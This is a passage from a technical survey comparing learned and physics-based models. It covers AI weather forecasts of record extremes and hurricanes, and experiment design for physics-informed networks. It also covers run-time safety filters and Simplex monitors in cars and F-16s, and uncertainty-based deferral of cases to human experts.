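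*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each grid cell and calendar month, the study took the most extreme value between 1979 and 2017, roughly the period of the training data, and counted every later value beyond it as a record. In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land. These totals often include the same event in many neighbouring cells.

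Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models did better on wind. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on predictions near the most extreme value in the training data.

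If researchers score only the days on which a record occurred, a model that predicts a record every day does very well, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and added tests that also count false alarms, and HRES still performed better.

The other objection is that the models were predicting different things. Many learned models that give a single forecast, including GraphCast, minimise squared error in training, which makes their output an average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi minimise absolute error, which favours the median, and a median also leaves out unlikely extremes. Suppose that tomorrow has an even chance of 36 °C or 40 °C, and that the record is 39 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 38 °C, which is below the record and will be 2 °C too low if the record is broken. HRES is a single simulation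 of what might happen, so it can predict 40 °C. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this difference accounts for at least some of the reported weakness of learned models.

The argument explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but not fully why HRES had smaller errors on record days. A simulation with no better information than the network would predict 36 °C on half of those days and 40 °C on the other half, which is also 2 °C too low on average. HRES must have had another advantage, perhaps its finer resolution. An average or median of the possible outcomes also tends to be further below the observed temperature when a record is broken by a wider margin, so the pattern in the errors does not prove that there is a cap on the temperatures the learned models can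 predict.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give each outcome a probability. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score,

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of a record, and $o_i$ is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and false alarms count as well as misses. The table also includes the physical ensemble after a standard statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The ranges cover lead times from 12 hours to five days.

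| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction closed the gap in missed records, which means that much of the physical ensemble's problem was a bias that simple statistics could remove. However, the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. Only 72 occurred for every 100 it forecast, compared with about 97 for WeatherNext 2.

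In the European heatwave of July 2022, the physical ensemble's forecasts moved closer together but became less accurate as the day approached. Twelve hours ahead, all 50 of them were below the temperature London reached, while the learned ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near it.

The ranking of the learned and physical ensembles depends on which dataset they are scored against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, an estimate of the current weather that combines observations with a model. ERA5, the historical reconstruction that Zhang and colleagues used to define records, comes from an older version of the same system. The analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles still had better Brier scores than the physical ensemble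 for records at noon Greenwich time, but worse scores at midnight.

Readings from 5,778 weather stations are a more neutral test. On these readings, the learned ensembles improved the Brier score for records by 7 to 19 percent. Yet 50 to 52 percent of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physical one. Some of these misses occur because a thermometer measures temperature at one point, while a forecast covers a grid cell many kilometres wide. Even so, a warning system that relied on the better ensemble's highest forecast would have underestimated half of the records.

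In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the year 2020 using the same four models as Zhang and colleagues. They first converted each single forecast into a range of outcomes with probabilities, based on what had followed forecasts of that size. If a model predicts 37 °C before every 40 °C day, its forecasts then get credit for identifying those days. After this conversion, forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than those from HRES in most settings, even for record-breaking events.

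The conversion used observations from the test year, including the records, so no forecaster could have made it in advance. It was applied to all four models, which makes it less unfair than the leakage in the crack-growth example, but the result shows how well the forecasts could perform after an ideal correction. The grid was also coarser, with points up to 167 kilometres apart, and a grid that coarse misses many local peaks.

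These tests do not support a general rule that physical models are safer in unprecedented weather. HRES outperformed learned models that give a single forecast, but learned ensembles did better than the physical ensemble on heat in 2022. Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, and leave open whether the result extends to rarer events such as extreme rain. A local record may also be less novel than it sounds, because a learned model's training data can include similar weather from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, possibly for this reason.

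Neither study includes hybrid models in its main comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested none. Wessel and colleagues tested NeuralGCM, which combines a physical solver with learned components, but only in a separate analysis, because it runs on a much coarser grid and does not predict temperature near the ground. The main results therefore compare full physical models with models that have no built-in physics, so they cannot show the effect of adding physics to a learned model.

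### Hurricanes in 2026

Learned models have been most impressive on hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, its model's three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind extent were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The 2026 season confirmed the result for storm paths. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to September 6, DeepMind's path errors at five days were as much as 30 percent smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones. A method that combines several models and corrects their biases as the season goes on forecast strength best.

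Hurricane Isaias in October showed the clearest contrast. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the physical models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, but the hurricane struck near Destin, Florida. A preliminary analysis in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) shows that the two main physical ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model had the landfall time right to within a few hours. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

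ECMWF's own learned model seriously underestimated storm strength, with winds almost 29 knots too low on average for storms from 2025. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a second learned model, which contains no physical equations, on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict these errors. On the 2025 storms, which were not in its training data, the correction reduced the bias to about 2 knots. In storms that strengthened very quickly, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to 23.

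Maier-Gerber and colleagues attribute the original bias partly to a grid too coarse to resolve a storm's core. DeepMind's model predicts storm strength well with a grid about as coarse, with 28-kilometre cells. It also trained on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, which suggests that suitable training data can make up for much of the missing detail. DeepMind's researchers say they do not yet fully understand why the coarse grid works.

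These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because hurricanes are rare but not new to the model. Isaias reached winds of 120 miles per hour, and the training data contained many storms at least that strong. FourCastNet, another learned model that Zhang and colleagues cite, forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included such storms. The equivalent in a factory would be a fault that is rare in any one plant but well documented across thousands of them, and most kinds of equipment have no such archive.

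Accurate forecasts may also differ in how well they reproduce the physics. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) applies 25 physical checks to six learned weather models and one physical model during extreme events. Models with similar errors in temperature or wind sometimes differed greatly on these checks, and models that scored better on the usual measures did not always produce a more realistic physical structure. The checks measure agreement with ERA5, so any errors in that reconstruction also affect the results.

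### A test that would isolate the effect of physics

The weather comparisons have unseen conditions and strong competitors, but the physical and learned models differ in almost everything else. Most of the studies of equipment have the opposite problem. An experiment that answered the question would need to combine the strengths of both. Suppose that engineers want to know whether adding a wear law helps a network predict pump failures:

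1. They train two versions of one network, with the same layers, the same number of parameters and the same number of attempts at tuning. Only one version includes the wear law.
2. They give both versions the same data budget. If calibrating the wear law took measurements on 20 pumps, the version without it receives those measurements as training examples.
3. They add the best existing data-driven method and the physical model on its own, and tune both with equal care.
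4. They train on pumps that run at up to 80 percent of rated load and test on pumps that run above 90 percent. They fix this split and the analysis in advance, and calibrate the law only on the training pumps.
5. They score decisions. For each pump they record whether the model's prediction would have led the crew to stop it, and whether it then failed.

Another version of the model with a deliberately wrong wear law would be a useful control. If it did as well as the version with the right law, the gain would come from the smoothing effect of any extra constraint rather than from the physics.

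How models are scored can change which one ranks higher. Suppose a missed failure does as much harm as 100 unnecessary stops. Model A misses one failure and causes ten unnecessary stops, so its total harm equals 110 unnecessary stops. Model B has a lower average error and causes only four unnecessary stops, but it misses three failures, for a total of 304. Ranking the models by average error would favor model B, even though it does more harm.

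The main obstacle to testing these gains is the number of failures required. If adding physics cut the share of missed failures from 10 to 5 percent, a conventional test would need about 430 failures for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same pumps would reduce that number, but few operators have hundreds of failures under conditions that the training data exclude. The turbofan study used three simulated test engines.

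Researchers can partly overcome this shortage by withholding recorded conditions from training. Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the weather models and testing them on those events. Engineers with an archive of pump failures could do the same with every pump that ran above 90 percent load, as long as nobody had used those records to choose the network or calibrate the physics.

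## Physical safety limits enforced during operation

A run-time monitor uses a physical model to predict a command's effect and intervenes if the command would take the machine past a safety limit. It can protect the machine even when nobody knows whether building physics into the learned model has made it more reliable.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common form of it, the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

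- The primary controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot.
- The backup controller computes a safe command, such as full braking.
- The monitor checks whether the machine is about to cross a limit.
- The decision logic sends one of the two commands to the machine.

It isn't enough for the monitor to check that the machine is within its limits now. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no command can stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on. In each control cycle, the software goes through three steps:

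1. It calculates the state that the proposed command would produce by the end of the cycle.
2. It checks whether that state is in the safe set. For simple machines, engineers can calculate the set beforehand. For complex ones, the software simulates the backup from the new state and checks that the machine stays within its limits and ends in a condition known to be safe, such as standing still.
3. If the check succeeds, the proposed command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.

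The previous cycle's check already confirmed that the backup works from the present state. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, whatever command the primary controller outputs, as long as the model is accurate.

A monitor and backup make reliability much easier to demonstrate. Suppose a learned controller heads for a limit once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop it on one such occasion in 10,000. The machine then crosses the limit about once in a million hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three million failure-free hours to show that rate by testing the controller alone. To show that the monitor and backup meet their assumed failure rate, they would need only 30,000 failure-free demands (occasions when the monitor and backup must act). The test demands must resemble the real ones. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't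 have to verify the monitor again when they change the primary controller, whereas retraining a network restarts its count of failure-free hours. But a retrained network may approach the limit in ways the earlier demands did not cover.

Near the edge of the safe set, control can switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out actuators and makes the ride rough. Some systems prevent this by keeping the backup controller in control until a separate release condition is met.

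### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, $h$ is zero and may not fall at all. The condition implies that $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so if $h$ starts at or above zero, it never becomes negative. For the guarantee to hold, some command within the actuators' range must satisfy the condition at every point of the safe set.

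Among the acceptable commands, the filter chooses the one closest to the controller's proposal $u_{\text{des}}$:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u}\lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

This is a projection, like the layer that adjusts a network's prediction to satisfy a mass balance, but it acts on a command. For many machines the condition is linear in $u$, and standard software can solve the problem many times a second. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied the method to adaptive cruise control in 2014.

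Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier-function filters avoid the jumps of a switching system but need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid back-and-forth commands as a problem with these filters too, and favours Simplex where computing power is scarce and timing is tight. The two sources may disagree because the theory treats control as continuous, while a real computer updates its command at intervals.

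### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose that a car is $d$ metres from a stationary obstacle, travels at speed $v$ and can brake at up to $a$. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)$, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after stopping:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The distance $d$ alone would not work. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration $u$, so the condition would give no instruction to the brakes. With the stopping distance included, $\dot h=-v(1+u/a)$, and the condition becomes

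$$u\le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right)$$

The filter passes on the controller's acceleration or this limit, whichever is lower. At $h=0$ the limit is $-a$, which is full braking.

At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 33 m on a dry road with $a=6$ m/s² and 67 m on a wet road with $a=3$ m/s². The table shows what a filter set for a dry road allows at that speed with $\gamma=0.5$ per second, and the true margin if the road is wet.

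| Distance to obstacle | $h$ assumed by the filter | Highest acceleration allowed | True $h$ on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 67 m | +4 m/s² | 33 m |
| 73 m | 40 m | 0 | 7 m |
| 60 m | 27 m | −2 m/s² | −7 m |
| 40 m | 7 m | −5 m/s² | −27 m |
| 33 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −33 m |

At 60 m and 20 m/s, the filter calculates a margin of 27 m, but on a wet road the car can no longer stop in time. If a switching system waits until 33 m and then brakes fully, the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. With the gradual filter, a car that has held 20 m/s starts to slow at 73 m but still hits it at about 6.5 m/s. In both cases the software works as designed, and the only mistake is the value of $a$.

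Engineers can instead use a robust barrier function, which requires the condition to hold for every value of $a$ they consider possible. If the lowest such value is 3 m/s², the filter stops allowing a steady 20 m/s at 107 m instead of 73 m. The car then stops in time on a wet road, but it also brakes early on dry roads. The guarantee does not cover ice, where $a$ might be 1 m/s² and the stopping distance 200 m.

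### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The pilot is the primary controller, and the system uses a fixed manoeuvre and no machine learning. According to *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014), the software combines a digital map of the terrain with the aircraft's position and velocity to predict the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, keeping control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

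Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called on the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such crashes.

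An unconscious pilot cannot pull up, so there is a strong case for calling these recoveries saves. However, some pilots woke up in time to help. In two incidents over Nevada described in Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*, the system activated about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up. The number of saves does not measure reliability, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any needless pull-ups.

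The designers set a standard for needless pull-ups. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and triggered the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the pilots' choices and ratings to derive a limit of 1.5 seconds. An activation less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

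### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and accept commands from experimental software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test machine-learning agents in air combat. In earlier simulations, AI agents had beaten human pilots five times out of five. However, Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that those agents had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

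Flights with AI agents began in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reports that four developers supplied agents and that a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Fail-safes were in place, and according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

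These flights show that learned agents can fly a real fighter in close combat under supervision, but they are too few to show a low failure rate. Even if none of the programme's 21 test flights had needed a takeover, the takeover rate could still be as high as about 14 percent per flight by the rule of three. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system. Kohler does not report how often automatic limits changed an agent's commands. If they did so often, the clean record is due more to the limits than to the agents.

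The work has continued in other F-16s. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, July 2026) reports flight tests of AI-capable F-16s with a human on the loop.

### A barrier-function filter in flight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a barrier-function filter on the same X-62A in September 2024. They call it the first use of such a filter on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot gave the commands, but the filter could equally supervise a learned agent.

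Their filter avoids the optimisation, which would be slow for an aircraft model with many variables. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest safety margin along that path as $h$. It then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad\lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

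With a large margin, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has nearly full control. At the limit, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the change happens.

The team flew 14 tests in which the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In others, the aircraft stayed out of a forbidden area while the pilot tried to bank towards it.

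Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successful, but in some of them the g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The filter capped the commanded g-force, assuming that the aircraft's response would rise smoothly to the command without overshooting it. The real response was more complicated, so the cap did not always keep the aircraft within the limit. A safety margin on the cap would have prevented this.

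The flights included no runs with the filter off, so there is no baseline violation rate. The pilot's commands are a partial substitute, since they went far beyond 4 g and some would have taken the aircraft into the forbidden area. Deliberately trying to break the limits is also a harder test than ordinary flying. But even if the small overshoots do not count as failures, 14 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 20 percent per test.

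In a detailed simulation of the X-62A, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also applied a barrier-function filter to a neural-network pilot trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. After some tuning, the filter prevented safety violations.

| Case | Source of the commands | Protection | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
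| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Fixed recovery manoeuvre | In service since 2014 |
| X-62A dogfights | Machine learning | Fail-safes and safety pilots | Flight tests, 2023 |
| Singletary and colleagues | Human pilot | Barrier-function blend | Flight tests, 2024 |
| *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* | Machine learning | Barrier-function filter | Simulation |

### Faulty measurements

A filter calculates $h$ from measurements, so measurement errors shift the limit it enforces. If the car's radar overestimates a distance by 5 m, the filter lets the car stop 5 m too late. If the speedometer shows 19 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the calculated stopping distance on a dry road is more than 3 m too short. If the learned controller uses the same faulty sensor, it may make the same mistake at the same time.

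A bad measurement can also make the protection dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation system that causes Auto GCAS to roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, Auto GCAS checks whether its components are responding and whether their data are plausible, and it does not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed. The aircraft then has no protection from Auto GCAS until the fault clears.

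### When no safe command is left

In the braking example, full braking always satisfies the condition, but a second limit can rule it out. Suppose a lorry is following closely and will hit the car if the car brakes harder than 4 m/s². At 40 m from the obstacle, the filter requires braking of at least 5 m/s², so no command satisfies both limits and the optimisation has no solution.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives methods for finding such conflicts in advance, but only for machines that linear equations describe. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for when the optimisation fails. The backup cannot satisfy both limits either, so engineers have to decide beforehand which one matters more. If an aircraft has separate monitors for avoiding the ground and avoiding forbidden airspace,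 the software may deal with the ground first and let the aircraft enter the forbidden airspace. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

A filter can also stop a machine from doing its job while keeping it safe. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter may create new points where the machine comes to rest. A robot with its goal directly behind a pillar might stop in front of the pillar and never go round it. Stopping like this is harmless in a warehouse but dangerous on a railway crossing.

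### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A filter enforces only the limits its designers gave it. In some of Singletary and colleagues' flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which can lead to a stall. The filter had no limit on speed, and its model did not include changes in speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the angle of the nose and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

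Test teams can avoid some hazards by restricting test conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. The run-time monitor guards against collisions between the two aircraft, and a safety pilot is ready to take over. A minimum altitude rules out hitting the ground, and the test is limited to clear weather and pre-planned scenarios. The plan also assumes that the lead aircraft manoeuvres reasonably. In ordinary service, someone would have to enforce all these restrictions or extend the monitor to cover the hazards they exclude.

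An intervention may be dangerous in situations unrelated to the limit it enforces. For example, Auto GCAS must not pull up during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is too slow, and its designers had to think of each of these exceptions.

### Needless interventions

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that avoiding nuisance warnings ranks above recovering the aircraft because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

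A simple calculation supports the designers. If the system prevents 98 percent of ground collisions when it is on, and pilots switch it off for a tenth of their risky flying, it prevents only 88 percent overall. Raising the figure from 98 to 99 percent would gain back less than one percentage point, which would not be worthwhile if it led to more false pull-ups. Removing the off switch would not be an easy solution, because Hobbs and colleagues report that having one helped pilots trust the system. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection but fewer interruptions.

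Singletary and colleagues' filter had a similar problem. It began to intervene well above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the limit. Giving the backup a larger role near the floor would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

If the car's filter were set for wet roads, then at 20 m/s it would start braking 33 m earlier than necessary on every dry road, and drivers might well turn it off. Estimating the road's grip continuously would avoid much of this needless braking, but the filter would then depend on one more measurement that can be wrong.

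## Choosing which cases go to a person

A run-time monitor works when engineers can compute a safe command in advance. Many learned models produce diagnoses instead of commands, and a doubtful diagnosis can't be replaced with a safe default such as full braking. Engineers can instead have the model estimate its own uncertainty and send the highly uncertain cases to an expert. They call this active learning during training, when the expert labels the cases that should improve the model most, and deferral during operation, when the expert decides the case.

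### How a model scores its uncertainty

A classifier gives each of $C$ possible classes a probability $p_c$. The most common uncertainty score is the entropy of these probabilities, here divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$\eta=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose the classes are a healthy bearing, a cracked ring and a damaged ball. Probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 percent give a score of 0.10, and probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent give 0.94.

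A single network can assign 98 percent probability to the wrong class. Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, compare three methods that make several predictions for each case and average them before computing the entropy. One is an ensemble of separately trained networks. The other two are Bayesian networks and dropout (switching off random units), both of which Ramirez and colleagues tried on the transformer. If two networks in an ensemble of four assign 99 percent probability to a crack and the other two assign 1 percent, each network's entropy is only 0.08, but their average is 50 percent, which has an entropy of 1. The entropy stays low if all four make the same mistake.

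### Active learning on laboratory bridges

The simplest rule for active learning is to label the case with the highest entropy. But engineers can inspect a structure in service only in its present state. If they do not request a label at the time, they lose it, as *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) points out. In *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring*, Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025) therefore used a rule that handles each reading as it arrives. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and requests an inspection if the number is below the reading's score, $\eta$, so a reading with a score of 0.10 has a 10 percent chance of being inspected.

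They tested the rule on three laboratory bridges whose supports were in different places. To imitate damage, they attached masses of 21.6 or 64.4 grams to a 30-kilogram deck, which lowered the natural frequencies that the classifier used as inputs. Two of the bridges also went through freezing cycles, because cold changes the frequencies too. The classifier started with labelled data from one bridge and then monitored another as it went from healthy to damaged.

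With data borrowed from one of the two bridges with freezing cycles, the classifier for the other requested labels for 10 and 12 percent of the readings, depending on which bridge came first. A classifier that started without the other bridge's data requested 23 and 32 percent. The difference shows how much the borrowed data helped. Poole and colleagues also compared the entropy rule for selecting readings with random selection of the same number, and the entropy rule produced better classifiers. But in one test on the third bridge, which began with only 14 readings, the worst runs with borrowed data performed worse at some stages than the classifier without it.

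Entropy is highest near the boundaries between known classes. A new kind of damage may lie far from every boundary, where many classifiers give low entropy, and then nobody inspects it. Poole and colleagues' classifier gives high entropy far from its training data, so new damage should trigger a request for a label, but they did not test this. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) mentions another remedy, which is to inspect readings that are improbable under the current model as well as those with high entropy. The random rule also sets no limit on the number of inspections. Because damage usually worsens with time, a crew could use up its whole inspection budget before the most serious damage appears.

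*On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms* uses a rule based on the expected value of perfect information, which is the amount by which knowing the true state would reduce the expected cost:

$$\text{EVPI}=\min_a\sum_s p_s\,c(a,s)-\sum_s p_s\min_a c(a,s)$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of state $s$, and $c(a,s)$ is the cost of action $a$ in that state. Suppose a bridge has a 5 percent chance of serious damage, which would lead to a failure costing $1 million unless the owner makes a $100,000 repair. Without more information, leaving the bridge alone is cheaper, with an expected cost of $50,000. With perfect information, the owner would repair the bridge only if it was seriously damaged, at an expected cost of $5,000. An inspection that revealed the true state would therefore be worth up to $45,000. If the only doubt was between two kinds of minor damage that need the same repair,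 the entropy would be high but the inspection would be worth nothing. The calculation still depends on the model's probabilities. If the model wrongly gives serious damage a probability of 0.1 percent, the calculated value falls to $900, and the owner probably will not inspect.

### Deferral in operation

Coverage is the share of cases that the model handles without sending them to a person, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If the model sends 100 of 1,000 cases to a person and gets 18 of the remaining 900 wrong, its coverage is 90 percent and its selective risk is 2 percent. Statisticians also use "coverage" for the share of intervals that contain the true value.

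Costs can determine the threshold. If the model's leading class has probability $p$, an error costs $E$ and a referral costs $R$, the model should defer when $(1-p)E>R$. With $E$ at $2,000 and $R$ at $20, it defers when $p$ is below 99 percent. This rule assumes the expert is equally good at every case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes methods that also estimate the expert's confidence and defer when that estimate is higher than the model's.

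Selective risk leaves out the expert's mistakes. If the coverage is $\phi$, the selective risk is $r$ and the expert's error rate on the referred cases is $h$, the error rate of the model and expert together is

$$\phi r+(1-\phi)h$$

Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, built deferral into the training objective. Their network has one extra output for deferring a case. The objective multiplies the probability assigned to the correct class by $k$ and leaves the probability assigned to deferral unchanged. They prove that the best strategy is to defer every case when $k$ is below 1 and never to defer when $k$ is above the number of classes.

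Butt and colleagues tested the network on 266,170 medical device reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, sorting them into malfunctions, injuries, serious injuries and deaths. The network was 94.68 percent accurate when it classified every report, and 97.23 percent accurate on the reports it kept when it deferred about 10 percent to a person. Per 1,000 reports, the network would make about 25 errors instead of 53, and a person would review about 100 reports. Deferral therefore reduces total errors only if the person gets fewer than about 28 of those 100 wrong, and the study did not test human reviewers.

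The average is also a poor measure of how well the network classifies the worst outcomes. Deaths make up only 0.7 percent of the reports, so the network could misclassify all of them and still be more than 97 percent accurate. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicate reports of the same event may have ended up in both the training and test data.

Deferring cases to a person helps less when ambiguous cases are common. On simulated solder defects, deferral cut the error rate by 63 percent while the model still decided about 91 percent of cases. When Butt and colleagues made the classes overlap more, the reduction was only 19 percent. The errors were then spread over many similar cases, so referring a tenth of the cases removed few of the errors.

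A threshold can also send most cases to a person. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on steel surfaces and refers an image to a person if the leading class has a probability below 90 percent or leads the next class by less than 10 points. The network classified 268 of 270 test images correctly, but the rule referred 237 of the 270, or 88 percent. The second condition added no referrals, because a class with a probability of at least 90 percent always leads the next one by at least 80 points.

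The rule caught both errors, leaving none among the 33 images the network kept. By the rule of three, no errors in 33 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9 percent. Both errors were among the 14 images with a probability below 60 percent, so a threshold of 60 percent would have caught them with far fewer referrals. Engineers would have to choose that threshold on separate data, since choosing it on these images would use the test answers. They would also need to test it on poor images, because the referral rule was tested only on clean ones, and moderate blur, noise and changes in brightness reduced the network's accuracy from 99 to 39 percent.

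### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to a trained PINN in three steps:

1. Engineers set aside $n$ measurements that played no part in training.
2. They compute the size of the model's error on each one and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
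3. For a miss rate of $\alpha$, they take the error in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and call it $q$. The interval for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus $q$.

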